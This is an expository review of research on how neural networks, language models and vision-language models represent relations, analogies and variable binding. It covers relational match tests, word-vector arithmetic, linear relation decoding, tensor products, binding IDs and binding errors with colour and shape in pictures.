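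The CLIP-trained transformer got at least 97% right on new pictures. A linear probe on its middle layers could decode whether each pair matched. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the vectors of a matching pair made the network treat the pair as mismatched, while adding the direction for "same" had little effect. The relation can therefore be decoded, and altering it changes the network's answer, which meets the two conditions Lampinen and colleagues set for a representation. The direction did not depend on the objects' colours or shapes. A transformer trained from scratch stayed at chance (50.1%). It reached 94.1% only with both extra objectives together, and 77.4% on unseen combinations of colour and shape.

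The task comes from research on apes and children. *The codes of man and beasts* (Premack, 1983) reviews evidence that chimpanzees with some language training got better at abstract judgements, including analogies, but not at keeping track of where things are. According to Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015), only 6 of 29 baboons learned the task, which was to match a pair of identical things to another identical pair, and those six needed 21,000 trials on average. Four-year-old children could do it in eight trials without being told whether they were right.

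The four-year-olds in Christie and Gentner's (2014) experiment had an easier choice than it may seem, because neither option contained any object from the example that could compete with the relation. Younger children often fail when an option does contain a matching object. For example, when asked what goes with a tiger as a duckling goes with a duck, preschool children tend to pick another duckling over a tiger cub.

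In *Sensitivity To Relational Similarity And Object Similarity In Apes And Children*, Christie, Gentner and colleagues (2016) gave great apes and three-year-olds the same task, in which participants had to use matching positions in space. Chimpanzees, bonobos and children all used the relation when there were no object matches, the children more than the apes. When there were object matches, only the children responded strongly to them, although one might expect apes to be more drawn to familiar objects than children.

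### Object match or relational match

Minegishi and colleagues built their made-up-word test around this competition. Their pictures show rows of three objects, which come in three colours, three sizes and three shapes. The colours in a row follow one of five patterns: all alike, all different, or one odd object in first, middle or last place. The sizes follow one of the same five patterns, and each of the 25 combinations of colour pattern and size pattern is a relation. The two sample images share a relation but use different shapes.

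The relational match shows the same relation as the samples, but with a shape that appears in neither sample and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The object match contains only objects from the samples, but in a different relation. Matching by relation and matching by familiar objects therefore always lead to different choices. Each of the 729 trials appears twice, with the answers in opposite order, so a model that always answers "A" scores 50%.

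These are the rates at which some of the models chose the relational match:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | After reasoning step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4, smallest | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 4, largest | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5, smallest | 50.0 | 49.5 |
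| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than these. The table shows how size and reasoning affect the choice. The strongest models had already reached the maximum score on this test.

Larger models generally chose the relational match more often, though not with every increase in size. The two smallest InternVL3 models chose it about 50% of the time, the 8B model 28.9%, and the 38B model 100%. The 8B model scored lower than the smaller ones because it preferred the object match, whereas a score of 50% means that a model has no preference or always gives the same letter. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the models that preferred object matches but made no difference for the smallest Qwen model, which may not have been able to do the task at all.

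The rate also depended on the pictures. With more objects, the pattern is easier to see and each object stands out less. Going from 2 objects per picture to 20 raised the rate from 10% to 83% for one InternVL3 model and from 53% to 80% for a small Gemma model. Random variation in colour and size lowered the rate, most of all for small models. Minegishi and colleagues say this variation leaves each object's category unchanged, but they also note that colours become ambiguous at higher noise levels, where a green object can look closer to yellow. Some of the drop may therefore come from misjudged colours.

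Models could have used uniform shape as a shortcut, since the relational match had it and the object match did not. Minegishi and colleagues tested this by giving the object match a uniform shape as well. For six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this changed how often they chose the relational match by less than 2 percentage points, which rules out the shortcut for those six. All six already chose the relational match at least 89% of the time, so the test does not cover the weaker models.

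Some of the strongest models did worse when the samples shared only the number of objects, for example three red squares and three blue triangles. In that example, the relational match was three green circles and the object match was five red squares. GPT-5.4 chose the relational match in 82.5% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99.0%. The second-largest Gemma model fell to 57.0%, from 99.7% on the patterns of colour and size. A perfect score on those patterns therefore does not show that a model will match by other relations.

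### What a preference for object matches shows

Minegishi and colleagues treat the rate as a bias rather than as accuracy because neither choice in this test is wrong. A made-up word can name an arrangement or a collection of things, and someone who thinks it means "pictures made of these objects" will choose the object match.

The relational interpretation fits the trial better because the two samples have no shape in common, so only their shared pattern can explain why they have the same name. But a model that chooses the object match may still be able to detect the relation. GPT-5.4-mini preferred object matches when it answered directly but chose the relational match 83% of the time after reasoning in words, so it could evidently find the relation in most of the pictures.

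The opposite result is more informative, because a model can hardly choose the relational match in every trial, with new shapes each time and no help from uniform shape, without detecting something about the pattern. But Lepori and colleagues' version measures ability better, because it has a correct answer.

### Two competing circuits

Minegishi and colleagues explain the choice with two circuits, an object circuit in the early layers that groups images by their objects and a relational circuit in later layers that groups them by relation. When a model answers directly, its choice depends on which circuit dominates. They use "circuit" to mean a set of layers and heads with a measurable effect on the choice, and they do not claim to have worked out how the parts work together.

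The main evidence is that similarity between a model's vectors switches from object-based to relation-based, and that a few attention heads push the model towards one answer or the other. Further tests support the link with behaviour. Adding objects to the pictures clearly strengthened the relation-based grouping relative to the object-based one in five of six models, and noise weakened it in the one model where this was measured. In five more models, from three families, the head with the strongest relational effect was always in the second half of the network.

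I am less convinced that the circuits compete. Disabling the three strongest relational heads in the Gemma model only reduced its rate of relational choices to chance. If an object circuit had been competing with them, the rate should have fallen well below 50%. A model that could no longer make the choice and gave the same letter every time would score exactly 50%. The strongest of the three heads is also very close to the end of the network, where it may only pass on a choice made earlier.

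Minegishi and colleagues disabled the relational heads of two Gemma models while the models solved puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They measured accuracy as the share of correct cells, because the smaller model got only about 23% of whole grids right. In both models, disabling the three relational heads lowered accuracy more than disabling three random heads did. The researchers take this to mean that the models use the relational circuit beyond the test that first revealed it.

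The comparison with random heads is lenient, because most heads had almost no effect on the original test and Minegishi and colleagues left the most influential ones out of the random draw. Disabling three heads that matter for producing answers of any kind would probably also do more damage than disabling three random ones. A better control would be to disable heads that are equally important for some task that doesn't involve relations.

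## Relations as directions between word vectors

A network could store a relation such as "capital of" as a fixed step from one word vector to another. If the step from "France" to "Paris" equals the step from "Spain" to "Madrid", then adding the same step to "Italy" should give a vector near "Rome". The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that analogies work this way. Researchers call this the parallelogram model, because the vectors for the four words of an analogy form the corners of a parallelogram.

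### From family trees to matrices

Relations can be directions between word vectors only if the vectors are well arranged. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network can learn a useful arrangement from relations alone. The data were 104 facts, such as that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer, from an English and an Italian family tree with the same shape and twelve people each. The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the other person in the fact. Each person was represented by one active unit out of 24, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two. But the network had to pass each person through a group of only six units, which pushed it towards a compact description.

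After training on 100 facts, the network answered all of the remaining four correctly in one run and three of them in another. The test was tiny but not easy, because each person in it had appeared in training with other relatives and never with the right answer. Counting which names appear together would therefore have favoured wrong answers.

The weights showed that one of the six units mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Hinton had not supplied these features. They describe individual people, but the network learned them because they make the relations easy to express. A father, for example, has his child's nationality and is one generation older.

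In Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, a relation became an operation on vectors. Each thing is a vector $a$, each relation is a matrix $R$, and $Ra$ should land near the vector of the related thing. For example, the digits 0 to 9 can sit evenly round a circle, 36 degrees apart. "Add 3, and start again after 9" is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees). Training raises the probability of the right answer $b$ among all the known vectors $v$:

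$$P(b \mid a, R) = \frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_v e^{-\lVert Ra-v\rVert^2}}$$

The sum in the denominator pushes $Ra$ away from wrong answers. Without it, training could reach a perfect score by shrinking every vector to zero.

After training on 70 of the 90 sums with digits, the method got the other 20 right, using an arrangement equivalent to this circle. On the family trees it got all 12 held-out facts right, using only three numbers per person. It found both of Colin's aunts, though neither fact was in the training data.

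### King, man, woman

Representing a relation as a constant step between word vectors is simpler than representing it as a matrix, because applying the relation means adding one vector. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found such steps in word vectors that had not been trained on relations. Their Skip-gram method, part of the word2vec software, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it in ordinary text. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports, for example, that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

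Here is how the search works with invented two-dimensional vectors, in which the first number loosely measures royalty and the second femaleness. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", take the step from "man" to "woman" and add it to "king":

$$(7,2) - (1,1) + (1,3) = (7,4)$$

No word sits exactly at $(7,4)$, so the answer is the nearest one.

| Word | Vector | Distance from (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
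| queen | (8, 5) | 1.41 |
| king | (7, 2) | 2.00 |
| prince | (4, 2) | 3.61 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 6.08 |
| man | (1, 1) | 6.71 |

Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and single dimensions rarely have such clear meanings. Researchers also usually compare vectors by direction, using cosine similarity, instead of by distance.

### Why ordinary text produces these steps

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tested whether the steps depend on a neural network at all. They built vectors by counting in 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Each dimension stands for a neighbouring word $c$ in a particular position, up to two words to the left or right. The entry for word $w$ is the pointwise mutual information, with negative values set to zero:

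$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

This measures how much more often $c$ appears near $w$ than it would by chance. Subtracting the entry for "man" from the entry for "woman" cancels $P(c)$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid \text{woman})}{P(c \mid \text{man})}$$

The step from "man" to "woman" is a list of log ratios, and it matches the step from "king" to "queen" if the ratios match. Suppose "she" is 20 times as common near "woman" as near "man", and 20 times as common near "queen" as near "king". Then both steps add $\log 20$, about 3.0, to the "she" entry. "Throne" is much more common near "king" and "queen" than near "man" and "woman", but it is about equally common near both words in each pair, so each step barely changes its entry. Setting negative values to zero disturbs the pattern a little.

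The counted vectors contained about as many of these regularities as the neural ones. On a test of 19,544 analogy questions, an improved search got 68.2% right with counted vectors and 66.7% with neural ones. The original search got 45.1% right with counted vectors and 62.7% with neural ones. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network preserves patterns already present in the text and does not discover new ones.

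### How much of the success is relational?

Researchers normally leave the three question words out of the search, which can change the answer. If "queen" had been at $(9,6)$ in the example, its distance from $(7,4)$ would be 2.83. The nearest word would then be "king", and "queen" would win only because the search excludes "king". According to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), Linzen showed in 2016 that the computed point often lies closest to one of the question words. The step from "king" can be so short that the computed point stays close to it.

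Levy and Goldberg also showed that, for vectors of length one, the search is equivalent to looking for the word $x$ that maximises

$$\cos(x,\text{king}) - \cos(x,\text{man}) + \cos(x,\text{woman})$$

The cosine of $x$ with the combined vector is its cosine with "king", minus its cosine with "man", plus its cosine with "woman", all divided by a length that is the same for every $x$. A word therefore scores highly by being similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man". The formula does not compare one pair of words with another.

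A search that adds and subtracts similarities can go wrong when one similarity is much larger than the others. Given "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it returns Mosul, a large Iraqi city. With neural vectors, Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is 0.755 and Iraq's is 0.631, a gap that outweighs Iraq's small advantage from being a country, like England. The improved search multiplies and divides the similarities instead, so that one large term cannot dominate, and it returns Iraq.

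Levy and Goldberg tested the relation more directly by requiring only that the step from "king" to the answer point in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman", whatever its length. Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 9.3% on a set of grammatical analogies and from 62.7% to 14.5% on a larger set. So most of the original accuracy depended on the answer being close to the question words.

The direction between two word vectors seems to carry some information about their relation, but too little to find the right word among nearly 190,000. A search of the whole vocabulary for the right direction can return female words that have nothing to do with kings. On a third test, where the task was to rank word pairs that were already related, using direction alone raised accuracy from 38.5% to 44.8%.

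Accuracy also varied greatly between relations. Even with the improved search, neural vectors were 90.5% accurate on the capitals of common countries, 76.5% on male and female family words, 24.3% on turning adjectives into adverbs and 14.6% on currencies.

### Linear maps inside a language model

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer, the vector for a name changes from layer to layer as the model adds information about the person or place. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how the model gets from the subject of a fact to its object, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" when completing "Miles Davis plays the".

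They took the vector $s$ at the end of the subject's name in an intermediate layer, and the final-layer vector $o$ from which the model predicts the next token. The calculation $F$ that turns $s$ into $o$ runs through many non-linear layers. Hernandez and colleagues replaced it with one linear map for each relation, plus a constant:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is the Jacobian of $F$, a table of how much each entry of $o$ changes when each entry of $s$ changes slightly. They averaged it over eight examples of the relation. The constant $b$ is the average of $F(s) - Ws$. The Jacobian underestimates the size of the changes, so they scaled it up by a factor $\beta$. Unlike a probe, the map comes from the model's own calculation and needs no training.

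"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, including sports, capitals and the colours of fruit, using only facts that GPT-J already got right. For each relation, it checked whether a linear map, made up of a matrix and a constant offset, gave the same next token as GPT-J for new subjects. For 48% of the relations, the map did so for most subjects. A constant offset alone did worse, so the word2vec picture of a relation as a constant offset is too simple here. For "CEO of" a company, no linear method tested matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so the model must compute that relation in some other way.

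The maps also predicted the effects of altering the vectors. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took $o'$ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and ran the map backwards to find the change in $s$ that should produce it:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, the edit used an approximate inverse of $W$, because an exact inverse can greatly amplify small errors in $W$. For the relations examined closely, the edit worked about as well as copying in Cat Stevens's whole vector. For almost all relations, edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's own answers.

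The map can recover a fact that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and the model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the subject's name, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

### Why some relations are linear and others are not

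*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found the same spread in a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. A linear map agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

They then tried to predict, without using the relations, how well each linear map would work. They gave the model the name of each person, country or company followed by the neutral phrase "is known for", and again used Jacobians to calculate which tokens the name's vector made the model most likely to produce. If "Paris" ranked high for France, that counted as evidence that "capital of" was linear, although the prompt did not mention capitals. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear maps worked.

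Their explanation is that a relation looks linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. If they are right, a good linear map mostly reads out something the model has stored as a feature of France, much as a network could store "taller than Ben" as a fact about Ann. The map still does something relational, since a single $W$ picks out the capital rather than the currency or the language, even for countries that weren't used to calculate it.

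The number of possible answers also matters. Linear maps predicted the gender of first names much better than the score suggested, since few names are known for their gender but there are only two possible answers. They did much worse than expected on fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have hundreds of possible answers, with a different one for almost every subject.

Some high scores also overstate how well the maps work. Like Hernandez and colleagues, Rohweder and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer. When they asked which university people had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could agree with the model without identifying the university. They also chose the best layer and scale for each map using the same subjects they scored it on, which probably raised the percentages.

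Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps represent a relation better when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Valer and colleagues (2026) found that the same relation can be more or less linear depending on the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

### Vectors that trigger a task

A vector can also represent a relation without containing the answers. If a prompt lists pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", and ends with a new word, a language model will usually give that word's opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Todd and colleagues, extracts a vector from the output of a few attention heads while the model reads such examples. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the same task.

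Adding a function vector to a model's hidden state is an offset, like the step from "man" to "woman", and Todd and colleagues found that part of its effect resembles that of such an offset. They argue that the rest works differently. A plain offset would push the model's output towards certain words, so adding it near the output should work at least as well as adding it earlier. But function vectors had almost no effect when added in the late layers, and the drop was sharpest in the largest models. This suggests that the vector refers to a function, such as "give the opposite", which later layers carry out.

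### Do people's analogies fit the parallelogram?

In 2020, Peterson and colleagues found that the parallelogram rule was poor at predicting the analogies people produce. A simpler rule, which ignores the first pair and picks a word similar to the third word, predicted their answers better overall. Liu and colleagues suspected that the problem might lie in how people answered. Someone in a hurry may give a word that comes easily to mind, but still recognise a better answer on seeing it.

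One study gave the same 846 analogy problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. Then 390 people rated how similar the relation in the second pair was to that in the first, from 1 to 7. For one less familiar problem, "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

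On average, raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's, but by at most 0.18 points. The difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. These made up 64% of people's answers and 85% of the models', so the models' advantage came mainly from giving fewer weak answers.

To measure fit, Liu and colleagues used GloVe, a set of word vectors calculated from co-occurrence counts. They used each rule to rank about 2.2 million words and counted how many of the actual answers fell in the top 0.1%.

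| Rule | People's answers in the top 0.1% | Models' answers in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity to the third word | 84% | 89% |

The models' answers therefore fit the parallelogram better than people's do, but plain similarity predicts both sets of answers better than the parallelogram does. The top 0.1% is a lenient standard because it includes about 2,200 words. The parallelogram's top-ranked word matched people's answers only 4.8% of the time and the models' answers 6.3% of the time. The parallelogram did predict answers better than plain similarity near the top of the ranking, within roughly the first 33 words for people and the first 80 for the models.

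The best evidence for the parallelogram is that raters tended to prefer the models' answers where those answers fit it more closely than people's did. Greater similarity to the third word slightly reduced the models' advantage. Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms better, using word pairs that did not occur in the test. This doubled the share of correct first guesses, to 9.8% for people and 13.0% for models, and raised the correlation between the parallelogram's predictions and the ratings from 0.16 to 0.24. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

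These results do not show that language models use parallelograms. Liu and colleagues found that the parallelogram fit in the vectors of four open models predicted the ratings much less well than the fit in GloVe. They conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, but that neither people nor models need to use it to produce analogies.

### Relations that one step cannot represent

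A constant step $r$ cannot represent a symmetric relation such as marriage unless both partners have the same vector. If adding $r$ to Ann's vector gives Ben's, and adding $r$ to Ben's gives Ann's, then $2r = 0$, so $r = 0$. Opposites raise the same problem, since "hot" leads to "cold" and "cold" to "hot". The step from one word to its opposite may still solve a single analogy about opposites, but no nonzero step works in both directions.

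A matrix can represent a symmetric relation. For example, a matrix that swaps two coordinates turns $(2,5)$ into $(5,2)$ and back again. But the vectors need enough dimensions. When Paccanaro and Hinton used only two numbers for each person in the family trees, the spouses in two of the English couples ended up with identical vectors, so each person was represented as their own spouse as well as their partner's. With three numbers per person, the method got every fact right. A function vector avoids this difficulty because it only has to trigger the "opposite" operation in later layers, which can treat "hot" and "cold" differently.

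Relations with several correct answers are harder to represent. Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, but a step from Colin leads to a single point. If both aunts were at that point, the same further step could not lead from Jennifer to her husband Charles and from Margaret to her husband Arthur. Representing the relation as a matrix also gives only one point. In Paccanaro and Hinton's solution, that point was between the two aunts, 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, and the next nearest person was 3.06 away. A search for the nearest vector returns only Jennifer, and the method does not determine how many answers to accept. In a follow-up, *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledged that the original version could not properly handle several correct answers and extended it to do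 so.

A language model is less constrained here because it turns its final vector into a probability for every token, so it can give both aunts a high probability. The tests of linear maps do not measure this because they compare only the most likely token.

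## Binding: which thing has which property or role

Suppose a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If "Mary" is (1, 2), "John" is (3, 1) and "loves" is (2, 2), then "Mary loves John" becomes

$$(1,2)+(2,2)+(3,1)=(6,5)$$

"John loves Mary" also becomes (6, 5), because addition ignores order. The total records that Mary, John and loving are involved, but not who loves whom. Binding means keeping track of which thing fills which role or has which property. The binding problem is the question of how a network, or a brain, does this.

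A network can recognise all the objects and properties in a picture without binding each property to the right object. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), models such as CLIP recognise "red" and "square" but struggle with combinations of such concepts when a picture contains several objects, so they may confuse a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle.

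A network can also represent a relation without binding the right people to its roles. It might have learned that love involves one person who loves and one who is loved, and that it isn't always mutual, yet mix up the two people in a particular story. Training can store the capital of France in a model's weights, but the model has to work out who loves whom in a new story as it processes the text, and hold the result in its activation vectors.

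### Multiplying instead of adding

One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination of word and role, such as "Mary as lover" and "Mary as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing connects the two. The design also requires too many vectors, since 50,000 words and 10 roles would need 500,000.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how to build the vector for a combination out of its parts. (A rival proposal is binding by synchronised firing, in which the units for "Mary" and "lover" are active at the same moments.) The filler and the role each have a vector, and the method multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let the role "lover" be (1, 1) and the role "loved" be (1, −1). Then

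$$
\text{Mary}\otimes\text{lover}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{John}\otimes\text{loved}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Adding the two gives the matrix for "Mary loves John". Doing the same with the roles exchanged gives a different matrix for "John loves Mary":

$$
\text{Mary loves John}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{John loves Mary}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}
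$$

To find the lover in the first matrix, we multiply it by the vector for "lover", which gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1) = (2, 4). Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is Mary. The same steps with "loved" give (3, 1), which is John.

This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If "loved" were (1, 0) instead, the matrix for "Mary loves John" would have rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), and the same steps would return (2.5, 2.5) as the lover, which is Mary plus half of John. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible with a different read-out vector, here (0, 1), whose dot product with "loved" is zero. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so ten roles need role vectors with at least ten entries.

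Without the special read-out vectors, errors build up gradually as a structure grows. For random role vectors with 1,000 entries, Smolensky's formula implies that a structure can hold about 40 bindings before the expected interference equals the right answer in size.

The main drawback is size. A filler with 1,000 entries and a role with 10 make a matrix of 10,000 entries. In "Ann thinks that Mary loves John", Mary is the lover within what Ann thinks, and multiplying by that second role, also with 10 entries, makes 100,000 entries. Vector-symbolic systems avoid this growth by compressing each combination back to the size of its parts, so the fillers can be recovered only approximately.

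Today's language models have no tensor products built in, but their vectors may have a similar structure. McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a colleague tested this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) on seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. They fitted an equation that adds up tensor products and linearly maps the result to a vector of the model's size. When they replaced the model's own vectors with the equation's output, the model's behaviour changed little. They could also edit the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

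In another test, they fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the model builds "scientist as subject" from the same parts as other combinations rather than storing it separately. It does not show that the model could handle a combination missing from its training data, because that data surely included many sentences about what scientists do.

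### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model asked where Bob lives should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model gives each pair a binding ID by adding one vector at "Alice" and a matching one at "France", then a second matching pair of vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question, the model would look for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

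Adding works here, although it failed for "Mary loves John", because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If the model summed all four vectors, the total would be the same whichever country carried ID 1.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to the vector of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. This should swap the IDs without changing the countries. They did the same with the people. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text.

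| IDs swapped on | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of IDs made the model attribute each country to the wrong person, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the IDs to match people with countries, because that explanation predicts exactly which wrong answer the model will give and when two changes will cancel.

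IDs taken from one task can also work in another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, IDs from the same task gave 88%, IDs from a task about fruits 80%, IDs from one about coloured shapes 71%, and IDs from a task with longer attributes 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found that all the sufficiently large models they tried, from two families, used binding IDs, and that the swaps worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way, which they call direct binding. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines how the training data affect whether IDs develop.

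### Longer texts

Two or three pairs are a very small test. Other researchers concluded that an ID mostly records order, so that the model finds the second pair because it is second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with patching. One of their texts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the end of the second question into the first. The new answer depends on what the vector carries:

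| What the copied vector carries | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

All three effects appeared in the nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of one small model's answers, and many of its other answers came from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer partly made up for this imprecision. The model needs the pointer for questions such as "Who loves pie?" because information in a language model moves only forwards, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain the later word "pie".

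Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines the three signals and scored how closely its predictions matched the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95. Exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all the answers as equally likely. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

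*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that single attention heads carry order and name as separate signals. Changing one signal moved some of a head's attention to a different item, and changing both moved most of it.

An ID for each pair is also not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. All four places are cities, so the model must represent which person and which relation each belongs to. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models arrange such facts in a grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other. "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person (Jose) and the second relation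 (lives in).

To test whether the models use the grid, they asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never name the relation. Shifting the vector at "Perm" by one step along the relation direction raised the score of the next relation's answer and lowered the score of the original answer. Disturbing the grid directions reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random ones. But the texts were short and regular, so the grid may be less tidy in ordinary prose.

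### Colours and shapes in pictures

Pictures raise the same problem. People who have to answer quickly sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Psychologists think people avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) compared this human behaviour with that of four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

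The models always noticed a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects in the picture. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, because neither green nor the L shape alone identifies it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. In another test, the models had to list every object in a picture, and they made the most errors when objects shared features in ways that made them easy to confuse. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

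Campbell and colleagues take these errors as evidence that the models reuse the same codes for "green" and "triangle" across objects, which lets them describe new combinations. A model with a separate code for every combination of colour and shape would not be expected to make these errors.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, uses locations as the visual equivalent of binding IDs. When the model had to complete a caption that described every object but one, some attention heads first located the remaining object, and heads in later layers then retrieved the colour and shape from that location. Swapping the location signals of two objects made the model report the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases.

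These location signals were weaker when the objects shared more features. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair them by inserting the average signal for the same location from pictures whose objects shared fewer features. The table gives the accuracy on the missing object.

| Objects in the picture | Little overlap | Much overlap | Much overlap, with repaired signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
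| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of the gap, so weak location signals cause some of the errors but probably not all. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening similar signals also corrects binding failures in natural photographs.

Another remedy is to have a model describe the objects one at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When the pictures contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that listed the objects kept working, so the other had probably learned a shortcut. In counting, the direct copy trained on up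 to ten objects scored 0% on larger numbers, perhaps partly because it had never had to answer with a number above ten. Haputhanthri and colleagues note that the listing method needs worked examples for each task and would be hard to apply more widely.

Recent models still make binding errors, at least the small ones. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed 1,250 people and three light Google models the same pictures of up to 256 objects and asked whether a plain yellow square or cube was present. The models' error rate was below 5% when colour alone was enough to answer. When they had to combine features, it reached 40–50%, close to guessing, in the most varied large pictures. The kinds of picture that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too.

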